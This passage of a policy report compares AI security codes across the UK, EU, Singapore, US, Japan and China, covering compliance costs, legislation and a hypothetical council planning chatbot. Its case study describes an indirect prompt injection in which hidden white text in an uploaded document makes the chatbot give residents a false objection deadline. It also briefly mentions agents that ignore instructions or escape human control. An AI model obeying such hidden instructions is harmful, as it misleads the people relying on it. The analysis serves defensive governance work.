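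But only 15% of businesses had formally reviewed the security risks from their immediate suppliers, and 6% had looked further down the supply chain. Even a customer that notices a problem may buy anyway. One interviewee from a medium-sized retail or wholesale business had pointed out that new customer-records software did not support multi-factor login, but the company still adopted it. This is a serious weakness for a voluntary AI code, which relies on customers to reward suppliers that follow it.

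### What following the Code would cost

In the 2024 consultation, DSIT asked organisations whether implementing the draft Code would affect them financially or in other ways. Of the 65 that answered, 62% said yes, 15% said no and 23% did not know. DSIT also asked for data, but very few of the 35 organisations that explained their answers supplied any. Most wrote in general terms about costs, staff time and expertise, and some expected trouble finding specialists.

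These answers are not enough to calculate an average cost, and an average would mean little because the work varies so much between organisations. A business that builds a chatbot on someone else's model might spend a few days on permissions and logs, whereas a company that trains its own models would have to set up separate environments, keep records of its data and test every release.

DSIT accepted that the Code would bring costs, but argued that the impact of a successful attack outweighs them. It gave no figures, and the 2025 survey makes this claim look less certain for small businesses. Among businesses that had suffered a breach or attack, the median reported cost of the most disruptive one was £0, and the 95th percentile was £4,000. These figures mostly reflect phishing, not attacks on AI, and DSIT cautions that a survey of this size does not capture rare and very expensive incidents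 well.

Attacks also do not always harm the business that pays for security. If someone steals applicants' medical details through the recruitment tool, the applicants bear much of the harm, but neither the software firm nor the employer would count that harm among its own costs. DSIT's argument is therefore stronger for society than for each company, which is one reason to consider a law.

### How the consumer-device code became law

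The UK has already turned one voluntary security code into law. In 2018 it published a code of practice with 13 guidelines for internet-connected consumer products, such as cameras, speakers and toys. The government hoped manufacturers would follow it by choice, but concluded that change was too slow. Many products still had weak security, such as the same default password on every unit, and shoppers could not easily tell which were safe.

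Parliament passed the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act in 2022, and its security requirements took effect in April 2024. The UK government describes them as the first mandatory and enforceable requirements of their kind in the world. They cover only the first three guidelines in the code:

- **Passwords:** each product must have a unique password or let the user set one.
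- **Vulnerabilities:** the manufacturer must publish a way to report security problems.
- **Updates:** the manufacturer must state the minimum period for which it will provide security updates.

The other ten guidelines stayed voluntary, including one on making it easy for people to delete their personal data. The requirement on updates does not set a minimum period, so a manufacturer can offer a short one as long as it tells customers.

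These three requirements suited a law because an outsider can check them. An inspector can buy a camera, look at its password and search the manufacturer's website for the other two items. An outsider could also check a few provisions of the AI Code, such as those on publishing a vulnerability policy and releasing cryptographic hashes. Most of the others are harder to enforce this way, because an inspector cannot tell from a chatbot whether its maker modelled the threats properly or trained its staff.

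More than five years passed between the device code and enforceable requirements. On the same schedule, parts of the AI Code would become binding in about 2030, and by then AI products may have changed much more than cameras did.

Voluntary codes can be followed more widely than this. According to the UK government, all the major app store operators are implementing its code on app privacy and security. However, that code depends on a handful of large companies, which officials can deal with one by one. The AI Code is also meant for small software firms, hospitals and shops, many of which may never have heard of it.

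### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

In 2026 the government turned to law for some AI risks through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which it had not designed for AI. The bill expands existing security rules for essential services, such as hospitals and utilities, and for certain companies that support them. According to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), the House of Commons considered amendments from the House of Lords on 24 November, and the Lords are due to examine the Commons' changes on 7 December. The bill is therefore close to the end of its passage but not yet law.

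#### Whom it would bind

The bill would require regulated organisations to report a significant incident to the relevant regulator and the NCSC within 24 hours of becoming aware of it, and to send both a fuller report within 72 hours. Organisations would also have to report some incidents that compromised a system's security without interrupting the service, which could include the copying of a model or its data by an intruder.

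After sending the full report, data centre operators, managed service providers (companies that run other organisations' IT) and certain digital service providers would also have to identify the customers likely to have suffered harm and keep them informed. By contrast, the UK Code only recommends that Developers and System Operators support End-users after an incident.

The bill covers organisations based on the services they provide, not on whether they build or use AI. In the recruitment example, the employer would not be covered just for buying an AI tool, nor the model maker just for training the model. A data centre that hosted the tool might be covered, but its staff would be unlikely to notice hidden instructions in a CV.

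#### The October 2026 measures

On 12 October 2026 the government announced that it would consider using the bill against AI risks. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament by the AI minister, argued that the country could not rely solely on AI companies to assess and manage the risks of their own technology. Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) lists the main measures:

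- explore changes to the bill and related rules to protect essential services from AI risks, including systems that escape human control
- look at how organisations could identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not
- prepare a response to major incidents involving AI agents
- use advanced AI to find weaknesses in government systems, after two pilots that helped to identify and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities.

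Only part of this is AI security as the UK Code uses the term. Using AI to find flaws in government computers protects those computers rather than the AI, and an agent that ignores its instructions is a danger even if nobody has attacked it. None of the measures would make the Code compulsory.

A week later the government proposed an amendment to help it learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from happening again, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The government would set out the details in secondary legislation after consulting industry. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), a critical commentary, says a new clause tabled at about the same time would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. If so, the clause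 could cover foreign model makers that the bill's other duties would not.

The security industry's reaction was mixed. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks said in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) that the success of compulsory reporting would depend on how it defined an "incident" and "frontier" AI, and on which organisations it covered. She warned against heavy-handed regulation, but also wanted organisations to monitor their agents while they run, because many incidents are discovered only months later. Richard Wainwright of Okta, which sells login and identity software, wanted the government to consider requiring a way to switch off rogue agents. Both companies sell security products, so they have a commercial interest in the outcome.

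Baker's point about monitoring shows a problem with relying on incident reports. The 24-hour limit starts when an organisation becomes aware of an incident. Because the UK Code does not require operators to analyse their logs, an operator could comply fully and never learn that an incident had occurred. If the government wants early reports, it may need to require monitoring too.

#### Best practice for the most advanced models

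The government is also continuing with voluntary standards. In a speech on the same day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) announced that the AI Security Institute would publish an initial view of the areas where it wanted progress on technical standards. The institute, a government body, has more than 100 technical specialists who test advanced models. It says its work on best practice for the developers of these models is not meant to impose requirements. Like the EU's code for the most capable models, this work concerns a small number of companies, but no law equivalent to the AI Act supports it.

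### Whether to make the Code compulsory

Some respondents to the 2024 consultation wanted binding requirements immediately, and others wanted them later. DSIT listed immediate legislation among the "frequently cited" reasons for opposing its plan, but it applied that label to any reason cited by at least 15% of those who gave reasons, and few respondents gave any. When DSIT asked whether respondents agreed with its analysis of the alternatives, which included regulation, 64% of 98 respondents agreed and 20% disagreed. Support for legislation was again a frequent theme among those who disagreed.

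The government said it was waiting mainly because it wanted to understand the evidence more fully and wanted other countries to agree on basic requirements first, since AI companies sell across borders. Some respondents added that regulation would be a burden, particularly for smaller companies. The adoption of ETSI's standard in December 2025 has provided some of the international agreement the government wanted. The evidence is still thin, but the government could improve it by asking about the Code in its next annual survey.

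The surveys support the case for a law. Nearly half of the businesses that knew of government guidance did nothing about it, and few customers check their suppliers, so a careless supplier loses little business. A law would also protect people such as job applicants, who have no contract with anyone in the supply chain and cannot choose a safer tool.

However, the Code as written would make a poor law. It does not specify how resistant a system must be to attack or which updates count as "major", and one provision, read literally, requires a company that sells a model to destroy it. A regulator could not fairly fine anyone for breaking rules this unclear. In January 2026, ETSI was still developing its method for assessing conformity. Companies might also respond to such a law by producing paperwork. The Code already lets an operator use a poorly documented model if it writes down its reasons,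 and a legal duty to keep that document would not make the model safer.

Governments would do better to follow the device law and make only a few checkable provisions compulsory. They could require developers to publish a vulnerability policy, release hashes for any model files they distribute and state how long they will provide security updates. The Code does not require developers to state an update period, but this information would help buyers as much as it helps people choosing a camera. These duties would cost a small developer little. They would not stop data poisoning or prompt injection, so permissions, testing and monitoring would still depend on the voluntary Code and on contracts.

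The government can also promote the Code through public procurement, as a few respondents suggested. The growth of Cyber Essentials among large businesses suggests that suppliers respond to customers' requirements. A public body could require a supplier to meet particular provisions without waiting for Parliament to legislate, although this would not affect companies that never sell to the public sector.

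## One council chatbot under several codes: where the assignments agree and differ

A public body that buys an AI system has to decide what to require of each supplier, and the codes would lead it to different answers. Suppose a local council hires a contractor to build a chatbot that answers residents' questions about planning applications. The council and the contractor have to divide the work between them. The council and its suppliers are invented, but the UK government's implementation guide includes a similar example in which the council builds the chatbot itself.

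The contractor writes the system prompt and the surrounding software, runs them on servers it rents from a cloud company, and maintains the chatbot after launch. The model runs on its maker's computers, and the contractor reaches it through an API. When a resident asks a question, the software searches the council's document store, which contains policies, planning applications and the files that applicants upload. It passes the most relevant passages to the model, which writes an answer. The council offers the chatbot under its own name. For each code, we assume the council is in the country or region concerned.

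### The parties' roles

| Code | Model company | Contractor | Council | Residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Code | Developer | Developer and System Operator | System Operator and Data Custodian | End-users |
| EU AI Act | Provider of a general-purpose model | Supplier to the council | Provider and deployer of the chatbot | No duties |
| Singapore | Supplier | Supplier, and probably a system owner | System owner | No duties |
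| US (DHS) | AI developer | AI developer | Infrastructure operator, if the framework applies | No duties |
| Japan | Developer | Provider | Business user, and probably a provider | Outside the guidelines |
| China (version 1.0) | Model developer | Service provider | User in a key area | General users |

The table uses version 1.0 of China's framework because version 2.0 no longer gives each group separate guidance. The cloud company has a role only in the DHS framework.

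The council's role varies most between the codes. Under the AI Act, an organisation that has a system developed and puts it into service under its own name is the provider, even if it wrote none of the software. If the contractor supplied the same chatbot under its own brand, the contractor would be the provider and the council only a deployer. Planning advice is probably not a high-risk use under the Act, so neither would have the duty to secure high-risk systems, and the change of role would make little difference to security.

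Japan's guidelines treat the council as a business user when its planning officers use the chatbot, but the council also supplies the service to the public, as a provider does. In the US, the DHS framework includes government services among its 16 sectors, but few people would call a planning chatbot critical infrastructure. If the framework did not apply, the council could use NIST's draft profile, but it would have to assign the roles itself.

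### A planning statement with hidden instructions

An applicant who wants to avoid objections uploads a planning statement that contains white text on a white background. The text instructs any AI system that reads it to say that the deadline for comments has passed. The chatbot follows the instruction, and for two weeks it tells neighbours that they are too late to object. Tighter permissions would not have prevented this, because the chatbot only searched the store and answered questions.

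| Code | Prevent | Detect | Report | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Code | Model company, contractor and council | Contractor and council must keep logs but are only advised to analyse them | Nobody has to tell the authorities or the model company | Contractor and council follow a recovery plan; model company supplies a patch where possible |
| EU AI Act | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
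| Singapore | Council | Contractor watches behaviour; council may log inputs | Nobody named | Council, through its incident plan |
| US (DHS) | Model company and contractor; council adds safety mechanisms | All of them and the cloud company, with no lead | Model company and contractor communicate risks | Model company and contractor address risks; council keeps a backup |
| Japan | Model company trains the model to resist; contractor checks documents and outputs | Contractor | Contractor tells the council | Contractor |
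| China (version 1.0) | Model company tests the model; contractor assesses the product | Contractor, in real time | Contractor tells the authorities | Council switches to manual work |

The EU row is empty because the Act's security duties cover only high-risk systems and the most capable models. Even if the model company had one of the most capable models, its duty would mainly be to protect the weights from theft. If the hidden text had exposed objectors' home addresses, data protection law would have applied.

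The council receives the file first, so it has the best chance of stopping the attack. As a Data Custodian under the UK Code, it must check data as far as its access allows. It could use software that compares the text stored in a file with the text visible on the page, but planning officers are unlikely to think of this unless the contractor suggests it. Japan's technical guidelines assign this check to the contractor, which knows more about such attacks. The model company receives passages without knowing who wrote them, so it can only train the model to resist hidden instructions in general.

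Good records would make the attack much easier to trace. For chatbots that search documents, the UK government suggests logging the search terms and the ID of each document retrieved, and keeping dated copies of smaller reference collections. The guide lists these measures under the Developer's duty to keep an audit trail, so the contractor would be responsible for them. The response could then go as follows:

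1. A neighbour complains that the chatbot gave the wrong deadline.
2. The contractor finds the conversation and the IDs of the documents behind the answer.
3. The council opens the documents, finds the white text and removes the file from the store.
4. The contractor searches the log for every other answer that drew on the file.
5. The council publishes a correction. It may be unable to contact the neighbours individually, because the log might identify only sessions and not people.

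Only China's framework requires one of these parties to report an attack of this size to the authorities. Under the UK Code, neither the contractor nor the council has to tell the model company about it, although the company could use the example to train its next model.

Removing the file fixes the chatbot but does not restore the neighbours' chance to object. The council could reopen the comment period, but that is a planning decision, which none of the codes covers. The UK Code's recommendation on supporting people after an incident comes closest to covering it.

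### The model company withdraws a version

A year later, the model company announces that in three months it will switch off the version the chatbot uses. This affects security even without an attack, because the replacement may react differently to hidden instructions.

None of the codes sets a minimum period for keeping a model version available. The UK Code recommends versioned APIs and says Developers should share their maintenance plans. China's version 1.0 tells developers to keep earlier versions so that a commercial product can return to one. This could help if the new version failed, but only if the model company let customers use the old one. In Japan, developers are responsible for maintaining a model's performance after release, but this doesn't require them to keep it on sale.

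The duty to give notice is also incomplete. Under the UK Code, the contractor and the council must tell residents before they update the model, but the Code does not explicitly require the model company to warn the contractor. The UK guide fills part of this gap with an example in which a model company notifies customers before it closes a public service. The AI Act requires the company to keep its documentation for customers up to date but sets no notice period. A contractor that wanted six months' warning would need to have that written into its contract with the company.

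If the company replaced the model version without announcing it, somebody would have to notice that the answers had changed. The UK Code recommends that both Developers and System Operators monitor performance. DHS also expects developers to monitor their models, while Singapore's guidelines assign behaviour monitoring to whoever operates the system. The contractor is best placed to notice a change because it can send the same test questions every week and compare the answers.

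Several codes cover the move to a new version better than the withdrawal itself. Under the UK Code, the contractor and the council both have to evaluate the new model. Both also have to test the chatbot before deploying it, the contractor in its role as an operator. They could sensibly divide the work, with the contractor testing for hidden instructions and planning officers checking the advice. Singapore makes the system owner responsible for the risks of updates, so the council would be responsible even if it paid the contractor to test. In Japan the contractor would tell the council about the update, and the council would check that the chatbot still worked as specified.

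The search system may need replacing too. Many chatbots find relevant passages by comparing embeddings, which a separate embedding model produces. The UK government advises chatbot builders to include any embedding model they run themselves in their security checks. If the contractor's embedding model also went out of service, the contractor would have to process every document again with a new model, because embeddings from two different models are not comparable. It could scan all the documents for hidden text at the same time.

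### The council closes the service

When the council later ends the contract and closes the chatbot, it still needs the planning documents. The contractor has the logs, the system prompt, the embeddings and the dated copies. The cloud company may have backups, and the model company may have kept residents' questions.

Under the UK Code, a Developer or System Operator that "decides to decommission" a system has to delete the applicable data and configuration details. The council made that decision, so the duty falls most clearly on the council, although the contractor has most of the material and could argue that it only carried out its customer's decision. The Code does not require the cloud company to delete its backups, and the model company is not retiring anything. As Data Custodian, the council would also verify the deletion, so it should ask both suppliers for written confirmation.

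Singapore's guidelines don't assign disposal to anyone, but the council is their intended reader. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Launch of Guidelines and Companion Guide on Securing Artificial Intelligence Systems* refers to disposing of "data and model artefacts", which could include the logs and embeddings. JD Supra's *Singapore Cybersecurity Agency Publishes Guidelines on Securing AI Systems* summarises the measure as covering "training data and AI models". The council has neither, so a manager who read only the summary might conclude that there was nothing to delete.

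The AI Act, the DHS framework and Japan's guidelines do not assign anyone to dispose of this chatbot. China's version 1.0 assigns a disposal duty only to the model company, and only for user data. Personal data laws fill some of the gap in the EU, Japan and China.

None of the codes names a party to deal with a leak from an AI system that has already closed, so the council should also name one in the contract. If a forgotten backup leaks a year after the chatbot closes, the contractor may have moved its staff to other work, and the incident plan probably ended with the service.

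### The main duty-holder at each stage

The table matches each code's roles to the parties in the example. The EU column assumes the model has systemic risk and the chatbot is not high-risk. "Implied" means the text addresses the council but does not name anyone to do the task.

| Stage | UK Code | EU AI Act | Singapore | US (DHS) | Japan | China (version 1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Model company, contractor and council | Model company | Council | Model company and contractor | Model company and contractor | Model company |
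| Development | Model company and contractor | Model company | Council (implied) | Model company and contractor | Model company and contractor | Model company |
| Deployment | Contractor and council | Model company, for documentation only | Council | Council | Contractor | Contractor |
| Maintenance | Model company for patches; contractor and council for logs | Model company | Council; contractor for behaviour | All three and the cloud company | Contractor | Contractor |
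| End of life | Council | Model company, for weights only | Council (implied) | Nobody | Nobody | Model company, for user data |

Five of the six texts assign security work to the model company during development, but Singapore's guidelines apply to the company only through what the council asks of it. The texts diverge once the chatbot is in use. A council that followed Japan's guidelines could leave much of the security work to its contractor, whereas one that followed Singapore's would be responsible for most of that work.

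**Cloud companies.** Outside the DHS framework, the contractor would have to get any security commitments from the cloud company by contract. This would matter little for the hidden text, because the cloud company would see only normal traffic, but it matters a good deal for deleting backups.

**Data suppliers.** Only the UK Code gives a separate role to whoever controls the data. Joint supply-chain guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners (2025) comes close, as it covers organisations that outsource an entire AI system and provide only the training data. A council that supplied only documents would be in a similar position.

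**Users.** Only the UK Code and China's version 1.0 include expectations of residents, mainly that they be careful with sensitive information. Residents can also help detect an attack. In the example, a neighbour's complaint starts the investigation, so the council should make it easy to report a wrong answer.

If the contractor had downloaded an open-weight model, the withdrawal would have been less urgent because the contractor's copy would have kept working, though without further patches. The contractor would also have had to protect the model files and delete them at the end. The UK Code would still have required the original developer to publish hashes, while the EU relaxes several duties for open models.

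The developer of an open model may not know whom to warn about a fault. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined how applications adopt vulnerable models and found that no existing mechanism connects a model file to the applications that use it. The study could trace how faulty models spread only by combining several unconnected data sources. Ordinary software usually declares the libraries it depends on, but a model can be fine-tuned several times without anyone recording its origin. A contractor that wanted warnings would therefore have to record the model's origin itself and watch for announcements.

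### Published comparisons of the codes

Standards bodies and researchers have published several ways to compare these texts, but most compare them by topic rather than by who is responsible. ETSI's report on the AI Act, for example, goes through the Act article by article. Cadzow writes in *Polish presidency AI workshop* that the report is meant to compare the Act's requirements for standards with the work planned by all of ETSI's technical groups, to find gaps and ways to fill them. This helps a committee decide which standard to write next, but it does not show the council whether to expect a particular task from its contractor.

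EN 304 223 comes closest to comparing roles, because it links ETSI's own roles to those in the Act, but the link doesn't cover the council's case. ETSI expects an operator to become a provider by changing the system, while the council would become one just by putting its name on the chatbot. A council that relied on the standard could therefore think it was only a deployer. This would matter more if it later bought a high-risk system in the same way.

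*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) proposes a method for scoring national policies. One criterion is lifecycle coverage, with separate questions on stages such as design, deployment and decommissioning. Scores for decommissioning range from 1, for a policy that does not consider it, to 5, for a comprehensive framework that includes data retention, model updates and system retirement. On a plain reading, the UK Code would probably score 4, because it requires deletion but does not cover retention. Singapore's 2024 guidelines would score 2 or 3, and the DHS duties and Japan's business guidelines would score 1.

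A score like this would help a government find subjects missing from a code. But the decommissioning scale does not measure whether a code assigns the work to anyone, so a code could get the top score and still leave it unclear whether the council or the contractor is responsible for the logs.

Four of the governments in this comparison have also issued advice together. BABL AI's *International Cybersecurity Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on AI and Machine Learning* lists agencies from Japan, Singapore, the UK and the US among those that issued the supply-chain guidance. The EU and China did not take part. In the guidance, NCSC-NZ and its partners tell organisations to put cyber security requirements in their contracts and to outline how the parties share responsibility. The four governments divide duties differently in their own codes, but they agree that a customer should settle the division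 in writing.

### Research on responsibility gaps

The council has a contract with the contractor but none with the model company or the cloud company. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) explains the term "accountability horizon", which Cobbe and colleagues (2023) use for the limit of what an organisation can see beyond its contractual partners. The same paper cites Widder and Nafus (2023), who found that guidelines on responsible AI often assume central control and do not match what engineers in a supply chain do, a weakness that Singapore's focus on the system owner shares.

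Drawing the supply chain can show the council parts of it that it can't otherwise see. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) represents a chain as a directed graph, in which each point is a component with a party responsible for it and arrows show what feeds into what. In the chatbot's graph, arrows would run from the model and the document store to the contractor's software. The hidden text reached the software from the document store, so checks on the model's training data could not have caught it. The graph would also show that every answer depends on one model company, which is why the withdrawal affected the whole service.

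Residents can see even less. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) points out that nothing in a model's output identifies the company behind it. A neighbour who received the wrong deadline could not tell from the answer whose model had produced it, and would have to complain to the council. The paper argues that because people design AI supply chains, they can redesign them to reduce such differences in information. The council could start by publishing the names of its suppliers.

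Information can also fail to reach the customer. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that knowledge of risks stays with individual suppliers, most likely because they want to keep it confidential. It adds that some risks come from interactions between several suppliers' technologies and appear only when the customer starts using the system. The hidden text attack, for example, depended on three fairly ordinary choices: the model tended to follow instructions, the contractor's software passed it text from strangers, and the council let applicants add files to the store without checking them.

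The paper proposes dividing responsibility according to what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented, but it keeps primary responsibility with the organisation that uses the system. By this test, the contractor would bear a large share of the blame for the wrong deadlines, because it chose to feed uploaded files to the model and should have known the danger. The council's share would depend on whether the contractor had warned it. This approach is fairer than assigning all responsibility to one party but harder to apply in advance, because nobody yet knows which combination of choices will fail.

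A register could make the division of duties clearer before anything goes wrong. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes an AI system as a stack of layers, from the computers to the records of what the system did, and proposes recording who holds each layer. Registering the council as the chatbot's owner would not by itself make it responsible for layers it cannot control, which would reduce the effect of the AI Act's rule on names. However, control can be hard to define, since the council cannot alter the model but can choose a different one.

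*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) considers cases where the parties still disagree after someone suffers harm. It notes that a victim may struggle to prove how much each company contributed, especially without access to proprietary systems. It suggests following the US law on cleaning up polluted sites, under which each contributor pays its share unless it can show otherwise. A resident who lost money because of the chatbot would then not have to work out whether the model, the software or the document store was at fault.

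Such a rule would give all three organisations a reason to keep good records, which the voluntary codes encourage but cannot enforce. But it could be hard on the contractor, which might need test results held only by the model company to show that the fault lay in the model. Under the UK Code, the company "should" share those results but does not have to.
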